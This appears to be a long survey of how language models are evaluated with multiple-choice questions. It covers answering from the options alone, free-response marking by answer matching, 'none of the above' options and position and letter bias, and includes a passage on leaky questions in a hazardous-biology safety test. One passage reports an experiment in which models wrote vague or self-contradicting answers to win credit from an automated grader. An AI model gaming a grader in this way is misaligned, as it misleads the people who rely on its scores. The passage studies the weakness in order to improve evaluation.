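A test-taker who always picks the most written-about option will also beat chance, though usually not by much. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) measured this in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, using four sets of science questions, three of them from university courses. They combined each item's options, without the stem, into one search query and retrieved the five closest passages from English Wikipedia. They counted each passage towards the option it most resembled.

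With the original distractors, the option with the most passages was the key more often than chance on all four sets, by between 0.9 and 9.0 points. The largest gain was on SciQ, a public set of science questions, where that option was the key 34.0% of the time instead of 25%. When models wrote the SciQ distractors, the figure rose to 39.0% with the largest Qwen3 model in the study but fell to 19.4% with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model whose distractors were apparently more common than the keys.

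The measure may partly reflect how much an option resembles the others. The search uses all the options at once, so this resemblance could bring up more passages for an option even if people don't write about it more. The effect also wasn't consistent in a larger and more varied collection of texts.

The Wikipedia measure doesn't seem to work through familiarity, at least for people. Zotos and colleagues asked 106 people which option the general public would be most likely to recognize, and their choices either had no clear relation to the measure or went slightly against it. This may be because people don't bother to write down what everybody knows. In Google's collection of books, for example, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana".

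### Cues or knowledge?

These results feed an argument against ordinary multiple-choice scores, which has three premises:

1. Models can often find the key without the question.
2. They do it with cues that have little to do with the subject of the test.
3. They use the same cues when they can see the question.

If all three are true, the scores overstate what models know. Everyone in the dispute accepts that models can find the correct answer without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found the same result in 12 models, without training them on the options, in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025). GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, or 41% after correcting for chance.

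They disagree that superficial cues mostly explain this. They had models write out their reasoning and sorted 180 of these explanations for ARC questions by strategy. Some models did use superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options, identified what the options had in common, or worked out what the question must have been. If the options are coal, oil, natural gas and wind, the question is probably which one is renewable, and a test-taker needs to know something about energy to see that.

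When a model guessed at the hidden question before choosing an answer, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time if the answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest of twelve models could reconstruct about a quarter of hidden medical questions from their four options, and the models that did this best also tended to score best on the ordinary test.

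The explanations may not show how the models chose their answers. In one of several checks, Balepur and colleagues altered the options, for example by listing the right answer twice, and the three models always either mentioned the change or switched answers. The explanations are therefore useful evidence, but a model could still pick an option because of its wording and then think of a question to suit it. The models may also have seen some of these public questions in training, although none of the questions they guessed matched the original wording exactly.

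It is also hard to distinguish a shallow shortcut from real knowledge. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other options belong in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues count this as shallow, but choosing wind because the other options are fossil fuels uses the same reasoning with a more relevant category. The flaw in the kitchen example is easy to fix. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle.

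Ovcharov's results suggest that knowledge matters a lot for the strongest models. The questions come from an exam for Ukrainian judges, and most of the options are statements of law that make sense on their own. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option has "various" instead of "minor". Somebody who knows the civil code can spot the right phrase without seeing the question. Simple cues help little here, since always choosing the longest option scores 27.8%.

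Ovcharov tried to fix the exam by removing the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer from the options alone. Ovcharov gave Haiku each set of options in eight random orders and kept a question only if Haiku was right at most four times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Most weaker models scored about what their tendency to favour certain letters would predict.

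The exam had been public since July 2024, so the strong models might have memorized it. To check, Ovcharov hid a distractor and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the original wording in 8.6% of cases, so it may have seen some of the questions. But it did no better on those questions than on the rest when answering blind, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of its score.

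Ovcharov replaced the distractors with the right answers to other questions, so that every option was real law. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy when shown only the options then fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Ovcharov considers the new set just as exploitable, because a test-taker could avoid the options Sonnet picks. But guessing among the other three options would give the right answer only about 28% of the time. A trained classifier might find a better rule.

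LEXam, a test drawn from Swiss law exams, avoids the problem. Its four-option questions list several statements in the stem, and the options are combinations of those statements, such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% without the stem and 80.8% with it.

### What happens when the question is there

A model that can pick the correct answer from the options alone may not use that ability when it also sees the question, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, a student who could guess from the length of the answers may still prefer to solve the problem. A model's choices-only accuracy therefore can't show on its own that its score with the question is too high.

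On 400 of the questions that survived Ovcharov's filter, GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% with the question and 52.4% without it. So on at least 43% of them, it was right with the question and wrong without it. We can't tell from the two scores how it chose on the others when it had the question. A model that recognizes a correct legal rule among three false ones already knows some law, so the difference between the scores shouldn't be treated as its knowledge of law.

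The cues matter most on questions that the model can't answer properly. The correction for chance assumes that it guesses blindly on those. If it instead gets a share c of them right from the options alone, an accuracy of A means that it knows a share p of the whole test:

p = (A − c)/(1 − c)

If a model scores 70% on MMLU and guesses blindly when it doesn't know, c is 25% and p is 60%. If it instead exploits the options as well as the trained Qwen3-4B does, c is 39% and p is 51%. For a model that scores 95%, the same change lowers p only from 93% to 92%. The cues could therefore distort a middling model's score by several points, but they can have little effect on a score near 100%.

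The right value of c in this formula is the model's success rate on questions it doesn't know, which is much harder to measure than its choices-only accuracy. In Balepur and colleagues' test, GPT-5 Mini's choices-only accuracy on MMLU was 49.2%, ten points higher than that of the classifier trained on the options. Part of that score probably comes from knowledge the model would also use with the question in front of it, so using the score as c would subtract the same knowledge twice.

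Comparing scores with and without the question can still give a useful warning. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini and two other models were made to answer immediately and did only slightly better with the question than without it. The gap grew noticeably when they had time to reason. A tester who saw only the scores for immediate answers would have had little reason to believe those models were using the questions at all.

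### A test of hazardous knowledge

Safety testers sometimes want a model to score low on a test. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that roughly indicates whether a model could help somebody misuse biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it in *Deep Ignorance* to check models whose training text they had filtered to remove related material. They needed to know whether a model still had the knowledge or was just good at answering multiple-choice questions.

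The original test is poor at telling these apart. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models scored between 50% and 55% without the questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly, which left 868. These are the scores, in per cent, of a model trained on unfiltered text and one trained on the most strictly filtered text, both with the question present:

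| Training text | All questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Filtered | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

The filtered model had read little about the subject, but it did much better on the questions that other models could answer without seeing the question text than on the rest. We would expect this if it used cues in the options even when it could see the question. But those questions may also be easier or need only general biology, so the result doesn't prove that it used such cues.

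The choice of questions makes little difference when comparing the two models. After correction for chance, the filtered model's score is 54% of the other model's on the full test and 53% on the 868 questions. The choice matters more when estimating how much a single model knows. The filtered model's corrected score is 20% on the full test and 13% on the 868 questions, so a developer who used the full test could overestimate how much hazardous knowledge the model still had.

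O'Brien and colleagues also made a cloze version, scored with length normalization. They left out 197 questions that make sense only when all the options are shown, such as those with "Both A and C" as an answer, and kept 1,076. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version, but cloze scoring can miss knowledge that a model shows when it is given the options.

O'Brien and colleagues found the leaky questions using Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B, which are much weaker than today's best models. If Ovcharov's result with the judges' exam holds here too, a newer model could answer many of the 868 questions in the shorter multiple-choice test from the choices alone, so testers would need to repeat the choices-only test on every model they want to assess.

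## Recognising an answer and producing one

Options can help a model even more when it also sees the question, because it can check the options against the question. In one MMLU-Pro question, 14 grams of nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature, and the task is to find the total change in entropy. When Chandak and colleagues left out the options, Gemma 3 27B answered 2.89 J/K, which is the change for the gas alone. The surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains, so the total is 0. The ten options include 0 but not 2.89, so anyone who got 2.89 could tell from the list that it was wrong.

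### What each format requires

Chandak and colleagues write A for the set of all correct answers to a question Q. In free response, the model F receives only the question, and it is right if its reply belongs to that set:

F(Q) ∈ A

In multiple choice, the test writer takes one correct answer a from the set and adds wrong answers w₁ to wₙ from outside it. The model is right only if it returns a:

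F(Q, {a, w₁, …, wₙ}) = a

The second task is easier to mark, but the model only has to distinguish the right answer from these wrong ones. In the nitrogen question, 0 is the only option without a unit, which might be enough for the model to pick it.

Verification lies between the two. The model sees one proposed answer and decides whether it is right. A model that could always do this would also get every multiple-choice question right, by checking the options one at a time. The reverse isn't true, because a multiple-choice question is guaranteed to have a correct option. A model that can rule out three of four options will pick the fourth without knowing whether it is true.

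Producing an answer can be easier than verifying one. If a question has a single right answer, a model that can produce it can also check other answers against it. But if there are many, the model may be able to produce one without being able to check the others. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links. It can take much more work to decide whether two networks that somebody else drew have the same structure.

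### How a model can use the list

With the question in view, a model can use the options in several ways:

- It can eliminate options that it knows to be false and choose from the rest.
- It can work backwards. If the question is which number x satisfies x³ + x = 68, and the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5, the model can try each one and stop at 4.
- It can pick the option nearest to its own result. This corrects small slips, though in the nitrogen question it would lead from 2.89 to 3.2, which is also wrong.
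- It can see what form the answer should take, such as a name or a number, and how precise it should be.

The list of options also lets models catch errors. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models typically solve the problem first, and if their result isn't among the options, they try again or go through the options one by one.

### Options before the reasoning, after it or never

To measure how much this helps, Raman and colleagues gave their 27 models the same questions in several arrangements. In one, the model saw the options and then reasoned. In another, it never saw them. In a third, it reasoned first and had to choose a letter as soon as it saw the options.

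Raman and colleagues subtract what guessing would add to get a measure they call exploitation. If A_MC is the accuracy with k options, and A_FT is the accuracy in free response, then

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

This is the same as comparing A_MC with the score the model would get if it correctly answered every question it got right in free response and guessed at random on the rest. Suppose a model scores 50% in free response and 85% with four options. Random guessing on the other half would raise the 50% to 62.5%, so E is 22.5 points.

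Raman and colleagues report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than they did in free response, and that reasoning models gained even more. OpenAI's o3 can't have gained that much, because it already scored 77.3% in free response. Still, nearly all the models did better with the options than guessing could explain.

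Picking the nearest value accounted for about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. The share was higher in some smaller models that don't reason at length, such as Gemma 3 12B (86%).

Some of the gap may come from strict marking. The program that graded free responses rounded the reference answer to the model's number of decimal places and then required an exact match. If the reference is 3.3, a model that writes 3.33 is marked wrong, though it would easily choose 3.3 from a list.

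A newer comparison, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), found a much smaller effect. Its 11 models averaged 66% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 51% on the same questions without options. The highest score fell from 91% to 77%. Guessing blindly among four options on the missed questions would raise 51% to about 63% and 77% to about 83%. By Raman and colleagues' formula, exploitation is therefore about 3 points on average and 8 points for the highest score.

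In Raman and colleagues' tests, multiple choice remained a good substitute for free response when the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. The models then couldn't try out each option or start again. They could still guess or choose the nearest value, but these strategies help less.

This method has two practical problems. The first is that some models found the right answer and then chose the wrong letter, which happened less than 1% of the time with Llama 3 8B but 67.5% of the time with Qwen2.5 32B. Raman and colleagues therefore gave credit if either answer was right. The second is that most reasoning models start reasoning again when the list of options appears. The Qwen3 models let users switch this off, and they gained more from having the options during their reasoning than any of the models that don't reason at length did.

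### Harder and longer lists

Harder distractors did not reliably stop models from finding the answer from the options alone. Raman and colleagues showed models the options without the question, using both MMLU and the harder, ten-option MMLU-Pro. After correction for chance, most models without long reasoning did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, though they still scored above chance. Two Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning models had higher chance-corrected scores on MMLU-Pro than the other models had on MMLU.

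A plausible distractor is harder to dismiss at a glance, but a model can still use the other methods. If the option 5 is replaced with 4.1, for example, the model can still try each number in the equation above.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tried another way to limit elimination. They took five questions about the same passage, put all 20 options into one list, and asked the model to match each question with its answer. Most of the distractors for any one question are now options written for the other four. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. The models had to answer without reasoning at length:

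| Model | Own four options | Pool of 20 | Pool with unrelated distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 | 92.3 | 98.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3 | 74.6 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 46.7 | 76.1 |

The last column is a control that keeps the list just as long but replaces all the distractors with answers to questions about other passages. The models did better on it than on the original questions, so the length of the list can't explain the drop in the middle column.

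Eltahir and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns elimination credit. It is about 3 points for the strongest model and 24 for the weakest. Elimination may not account for all of this difference, because the pool also adds new distractors about the right passage, and a model with partial knowledge can prefer one of those to the key. Other models checked the pool and found a second option that seemed right for about 7.5% of the questions.

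The strongest model here benefits least from the short list, while Raman and colleagues found that large models gain a lot from being given options. These results are compatible because the pool of 20 options still contains the right answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash can evidently recognise that answer in the pool, but this doesn't show how often it could have written the answer without options.

### None of the above

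Another way to limit elimination is to remove the guarantee that the list contains a real answer. Raman and colleagues added the option "No other option is correct", since "none of the above" makes no sense when the options are in random order. On a four-option test, they put it in place of the correct answer in a quarter of the questions and in place of a random wrong option in the rest. Ruling out three options then no longer guarantees that the fourth is a real answer.

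The mixture matters because if the new option replaced every key, a model that always chose it would get full marks, and if it replaced only distractors, a model could safely ignore it. *CLEAR*, the study of medical questions, replaced every key. So did *None of the Others* (2025), which explains that a model can't get the right answer by association because the new key is unrelated to the question's topic.

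Older models did badly with "none of the above" as an option. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ever chose it more than 48.5% of the time when it was correct, even though the worked examples included questions where it was the answer. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU. DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.8% on the original questions and 65.7% when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer. Replacing a wrong answer instead made little difference.

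People show a similar pattern. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer.

The models' scores fell more than three times as much in business ethics as in mathematics. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and find that it isn't listed, but many ethics questions are about which option is best. If the best one is missing, the second best may be a reasonable choice. This can also happen in a factual question, such as one about the name for an unborn vertebrate that has developed its basic structure. The key is "a fetus", but without that option, "an embryo" looks like a good answer. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such questions with GPT-4o's help, but in a sample of 200, people agreed with only 72% of its decisions. Some of the drop may therefore come from questions that don't suit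 the change.

A model's tendency to choose "none of the above" also affects its score. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions that included this option. When the option was correct, the model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. Much of the improvement probably came from a stronger tendency to pick "none".

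Reasoning models can choose "none" far too often. When Raman and colleagues hid the question, these models chose it 55.8% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. Other models chose it 30.1% of the time. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often treated the item as a trick question. The largest DeepSeek R1 model in the study, at least, didn't show this bias on the full questions. When it reasoned before seeing the options, it chose "none" in only 6% of the cases where another option was correct, and in 58% of the cases where "none" was correct.

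How the tester offers the option matters too. Eltahir and colleagues removed the answers to two of the five questions in each group and counted how often models picked an answer anyway. The table also shows the opposite error, choosing "none" when the answer was there. All figures are in per cent:

| Model | Wrongly answers: pool | Wrongly answers: instruction only | Wrongly answers: printed option | Wrongly says "none": printed option |
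|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 67.7 | 49.7 | 33.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3 | 77.7 | 52.2 | 10.9 |

In the first two columns, the instructions allow "none" but the list doesn't include it. Qwen3-32B almost never answers "none" in the pool when the option is unlisted, but does so about half the time when it is listed. Its reading ability is the same in both cases, so a score for how well a model detects missing answers means little unless the format is also reported.

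Training models to be helpful may partly explain why they choose an answer when every option is wrong. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues found that models trained this way often did so, while base models got better at declining to choose as they got bigger.

### Can models recognize their own bad answers?

The results so far suggest that models recognise answers more easily than they produce them. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues seemed to argue the opposite. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. On ten of them, at least one model did better than people at writing an answer but worse at choosing the right one from a list.

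Underwood and colleagues tested this on their questions about the past. They took a model's answers that had scored below 0.5 and asked the same model to choose between its own answer and the genuine historical one. All the reasoning models beat the 50% expected from guessing, with accuracies between 71% and 84%. Underwood and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may have changed the balance between producing and recognising answers, or that historical imitation is much easier to criticise than to write.

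They describe their result as at odds with the earlier claim, but the two can both be true. West and colleagues' claim is about how models compare with people. If g measures how well someone produces answers to a task and u how well they understand them, the claim is that

g(human) = g(model) implies u(human) − u(model) > ε

where ε is some reasonably large gap. Suppose a person and a model both write a good summary 80% of the time, and the person picks the right summary from a list 95% of the time while the model manages 85%. The claim holds, although the model is better at recognizing than at writing. Underwood and colleagues had no human scores, so they couldn't test this comparison.

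The wrong answers also differed. On one summarization task, GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the distractors were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. The wrong answers Underwood and colleagues used had all already scored badly, and even the best models' imitations sound like a language model. A model may therefore have rejected its own answer because of its style. Claude Opus 5 did something like this in an informal trial, when it correctly identified a sentence about dress sleeves as machine-written and explained that a fashion writer of the 1870s would have named a fabric.

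Choosing between two answers is also easier than judging one alone. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) had models grade mathematical solutions and fail any with an invalid step, even if the final answer was right. It found a gap between producing and evaluating solutions in frontier models and in four open ones. These graders had no correct solution to compare with, while Underwood and colleagues' models always had the genuine answer beside their own.

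### Marking free responses by matching

To measure what a model can produce, the tester has to mark free responses. In answer matching, a second model does the marking. It is given the reference answer, so it doesn't need to solve the problem. Deciding that "half a metre" matches "50 cm" takes much less skill than finding the length.

Chandak and colleagues first tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems, because a rule-based program can tell reliably whether a mathematical answer is right. They compared each method with that program's verdicts on free responses by Qwen2.5-7B. Agreement is Scott's pi:

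π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of verdicts that agree, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
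| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

A tiny model given the reference answer did better than a huge one without it. Most of the errors in the multiple-choice row came from questions the model got right only when it was shown the options.

When the model judged each option separately, it scored about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But a pi of 0.43 at those scores means the two methods gave different verdicts on about 28% of the questions.

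The contrast between 0.97 and 0.26 somewhat overstates the advantage of matching. The matcher marks the same reply as the rule-based program, while multiple choice requires the model to attempt the question again. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so even a second free response would not fully agree with the first. The judge without a reference answer marks the same reply as the matcher, so 0.72 against 0.98 is the fairer comparison.

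No program can check whether a reply to an MMLU-Pro or GPQA-Diamond question is right, so two of the researchers graded about 800 replies on each test by hand. They kept the questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had only one right answer. On these, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two graders agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Multiple-choice scoring again agreed with the human graders much less.

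Without the options, scores on these GPQA-Diamond questions fell by more than 20 points, and the best model in that 2025 study got about 60%. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's answers dropped several places in the rankings, while some small commercial chat models, including GPT-4o mini, rose.

Switching from multiple choice to free response doesn't always change how models rank. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared the two formats on 850 pairs of results for questions about one day's news. GPT-5's score was about 15% lower in free response, but the order of the models stayed the same, so multiple choice would have been good enough for choosing the best news chatbot.

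Chandak and colleagues added up the cost of testing 17 models and found that matching cost no more than multiple choice. Models wrote longer replies when they were given options, and the matcher's short outputs added little to the total.

### Where matching goes wrong

Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their questions because they don't work without options, and they removed many more from law, psychology and history than from the sciences. A free-response score on the remaining questions therefore partly reflects a different mix of subjects. Some of these losses are avoidable. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, filtered out questions with phrases such as "which of the following", but their example, about which body cavity contains the pituitary gland, could easily have been reworded.

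Other questions have many good answers. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked models to predict which approach researchers would take to a problem. The models did much worse without options than with them. Without options, their proposals scored between 4.8 and 6.0 out of 10 for feasibility, but never above 3.3 for resemblance to what the researchers did. A sensible approach gets a low mark for resemblance if the researchers didn't take it. With options, the model only has to recognise the real approach, which is a different and easier task.

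The matcher can also make mistakes. Khatore and colleagues had two models write long answers, vague answers that covered several possibilities, and answers that began correctly and then contradicted themselves. These tricks mostly lowered the scores, but they succeeded more often when the matcher could give partial credit. With GPT-4.1 mini as both test-taker and matcher, vague answers improved the result on 3.8% of the non-mathematical GPQA questions under right-or-wrong marking and on 34.9% under graded marking. Part of that difference arises because any small rise on the graded scale counted as a success. The tricks were also fixed in advance, and a model trained to score well with a particular matcher might find more effective ones.

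The choice of matcher mattered more. Gemma 2 2B gave far higher marks than the others and passed every answer in some parts of the test. Good matchers can also disagree on hard questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, five models judged free responses from 18 frontier models to 79 GPQA-Diamond questions. The number of questions that all 18 failed rose from three, when one judge's approval was enough, to 19, when all five had to approve.

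### When recognition is the skill that matters

Raman and colleagues cite a study of chatbot conversations in which only about 7% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions, which is a good reason to do more testing of how well models produce answers. But people also use models to choose between search results, find the faulty line in a program or decide which of two translations is better. For these tasks, a free-response score could underestimate how useful a model is.

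Wrong options are also valuable when an expert has chosen them to test a fine distinction. Guo, Ge and colleagues argue that turning training questions into free response loses the contrast between the right answer and a carefully written wrong one. A doctor who can name a suitable drug may still fail to see why a similar one would be dangerous, and a question that offers both drugs tests this directly.

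Ordinary multiple choice is also an imperfect test of recognition, because a real list may not contain a right answer. All the search results may be wrong, or the program may have no faulty line. To test how a model handles such cases, a tester can remove the right answer from some questions and count both kinds of error, as Eltahir and colleagues did.

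## Changes of order, label and phrasing that should not matter

A school science question asks what type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, in that order, and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, correctly answered A. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) then rotated the options so that heat became B, then C, then D. The model still answered A, choosing electrical, then solar, then light. A test that used only the original order would have marked the model correct on this question.

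A model's answers are invariant if they stay the same when the tester changes something that has no bearing on the meaning. The tester might reorder the options, replace the letters with numbers or reword the question. For order, the condition is

f(x_π) = f(x_π′)

where x_π is the question with its options in order π, and f gives the text of the option the model chooses, whatever its letter. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, use a weaker condition, which is that accuracy over the whole test should stay about the same. A model can meet the weaker condition and fail the stricter one if a new order spoils 50 right answers and rescues 50 wrong ones.

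In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) checked three MMLU subjects by hand and rewrote options such as "Both A and B" before shuffling, because the letters would otherwise refer to the wrong answers.

### Early results

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and found that they tended to prefer certain letters, which they called selection bias. In one experiment they moved the key of every MMLU question to the same letter. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

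| Model | Original order | Key at A | Key at B | Key at C | Key at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA 30B trails GPT-3.5 Turbo by 14 points with the options in their original order but leads it by 3 when every correct answer is moved to A. Zheng and colleagues measure the bias by calculating accuracy separately for the questions whose correct answer is A, B, C and D, and taking the standard deviation of the four values. When every correct answer is moved to A, then to B, C and D in turn, the four resulting scores have a standard deviation of 9.7 points for LLaMA 30B and 4.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

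In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) used the answer key to look for the order of options that helped the model most on each question and the order that hurt it most. GPT-4 scored 57.0% on abstract algebra with the original order, 80% with the best orders and 27% with the worst. The gap between best and worst ranged from about 13 points for GPT-4, on a logic test where it scored 92.3%, to about 74 points for InstructGPT on the same test.

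These gaps are much larger than a single reshuffle of a test would produce, because the most extreme order is chosen separately for each question. A model that guessed at random each time would almost certainly be right in at least one of the 24 possible orders of four options and wrong in at least one other, so its gap would be close to 100 points. The measure shows how many answers are unstable, but not how far a published score is likely to be off.

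Alzahrani and colleagues tested 11 models on MMLU and found that small changes, such as using new labels or always putting the correct answer in the same position, moved some models by up to eight places in the ranking. When they shuffled the options in the three subjects they had checked, about 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. Those subjects have only about 300 questions in total and many of the models were a few points apart, so some of these swaps would probably have happened with any small change. But Yi-6B lost 8.3 points and fell from third to ninth, while Mistral 7B gained a point.

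### A preference for a place or for a letter

The letter A normally labels the first option, so a model that picks A too often may favour the letter or the place. A tester can separate the two by printing the labels out of order:

```
B. fuel
D. energy
A. matter
C. electricity
```

A model that favours the first place will now lean towards fuel, and one that favours the letter A will lean towards matter.

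Zheng and colleagues ran this experiment and another without labels. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the spread between letters was 5.5 points with normal labels and 5.1 with shuffled ones. Without labels, the spread between positions was 1.0. They concluded that the spread came mainly from a bias toward certain letters.

That conclusion doesn't hold for every model. LLaMA 30B and Falcon 40B still had a pronounced bias without labels, and the bias of two Llama 2 models rose slightly on two tests. Removing the labels also changes how the model answers, since it has to write out the option or have the option's probability scored, so a fall in bias may not be due to the letters alone. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, then shuffled either the symbols or the texts, and the bias changed unpredictably either way. In Ovcharov's tests on the Ukrainian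 judges' exam, models avoided the first option about as much whether its label was a Cyrillic letter or a digit, which suggests that they were responding to its position rather than its label.

Testers don't always need to know whether a model favors a label or a position. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that chose D for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as expected. A single order couldn't show whether the system favored the letter D or the last position, but moving the answer texts between the slots works against either bias.

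### Looking for the bias inside the model

Researchers have also searched for the model components that cause these biases. In a language model, attention heads carry information between words, and feed-forward layers process each word's representation separately and add stored patterns called value vectors. *Anchored Answers* (2024) traced GPT-2's preference for A to certain value vectors and to attention heads that gave more weight to A's position than to the correct option. Changing these components greatly reduced the bias. *UniBias* (2024) found feed-forward vectors and attention heads in Llama 2 7B that favour one option whatever the correct answer is.

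Some of the parts of a model that produce these preferences may also help it answer correctly. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) discusses "correct letter heads", which an earlier study by Lieberum and colleagues identified. These heads promote the right letter according to its place in the sequence A, B, C, D, and work less reliably with other labels. If a model finds its answer partly from a label's place in the sequence, that may explain why preferences for places and letters are hard to separate.

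Researchers do not agree on where in a model the bias arises. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) tried to reproduce a method that had located biased attention heads mainly in a model's last layers. It ran eight versions of the analysis using one Qwen and one Llama model, and none showed the heads concentrated in the last layers. In seven, the heads were in earlier layers than chance would predict. Even when changing a component reduces the bias, the bias may not begin in that component.

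### Why hard questions suffer most

A model's preference for a letter can change its answer only if the options would otherwise be close in probability. Suppose the preference makes A 1.6 times as probable as B, whatever the options are. If the content of B makes it ten times as probable as A, the model still chooses B. The preference changes the answer only if the content makes B more probable than A by a factor of less than 1.6.

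The radiator question was such a case. When "heat" was at B, C and D, the model assigned it 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, respectively, and nearly all the rest to whichever option was at A.

Ok and colleagues tested this on 41 open models and 12 tests. They asked each question once in every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once at each letter, and said a question flipped if the model's choice of text changed. They then compared pairs of questions in which one flipped and the other didn't. Typically, in about 85% of pairs, the question that flipped had the smaller gap between its two most probable options in the original order. The gap still helped predict flips among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so it measures more than whether the model knows the answer.

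Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's examples suggest that the distractors contribute to this uncertainty. One of the unstable questions asks what most items in shops are, even when they are on sale. The two leading options, "overpriced" and "expensive", are both reasonable answers.

Accurate models also have less room to flip. Every question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its k orders, so if A is the average accuracy over those orders,

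share of questions that flip ≤ k(1 − A)

A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can change its answer on at most 20% of them when the options are reordered. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that a study by Tamba of four commercial models detected position bias only where accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few errors to reveal it.

A count of letters can't show how often a model flips. Suppose one model flips on 40% of questions and gives 40% of its answers to those questions as A, with 20% for each other letter. Another flips on only 8% but always answers A when it does. Both choose A for 31% of all their answers and each other letter for 23%. Ok and colleagues prove the general rule:

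unevenness of all answers = share that flip × unevenness of the answers that flip

Unevenness here means the standard deviation of the letters' shares. A question that doesn't flip adds one answer to each letter, so it can't make the shares uneven.

### How much bias remains

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment of moving every key to one letter on newer models. These are the differences, in points, between the best and worst letter on MMLU in English, with the long reasoning mode switched off:

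| Model | Immediate answer | Immediate, five examples | Asked to think step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
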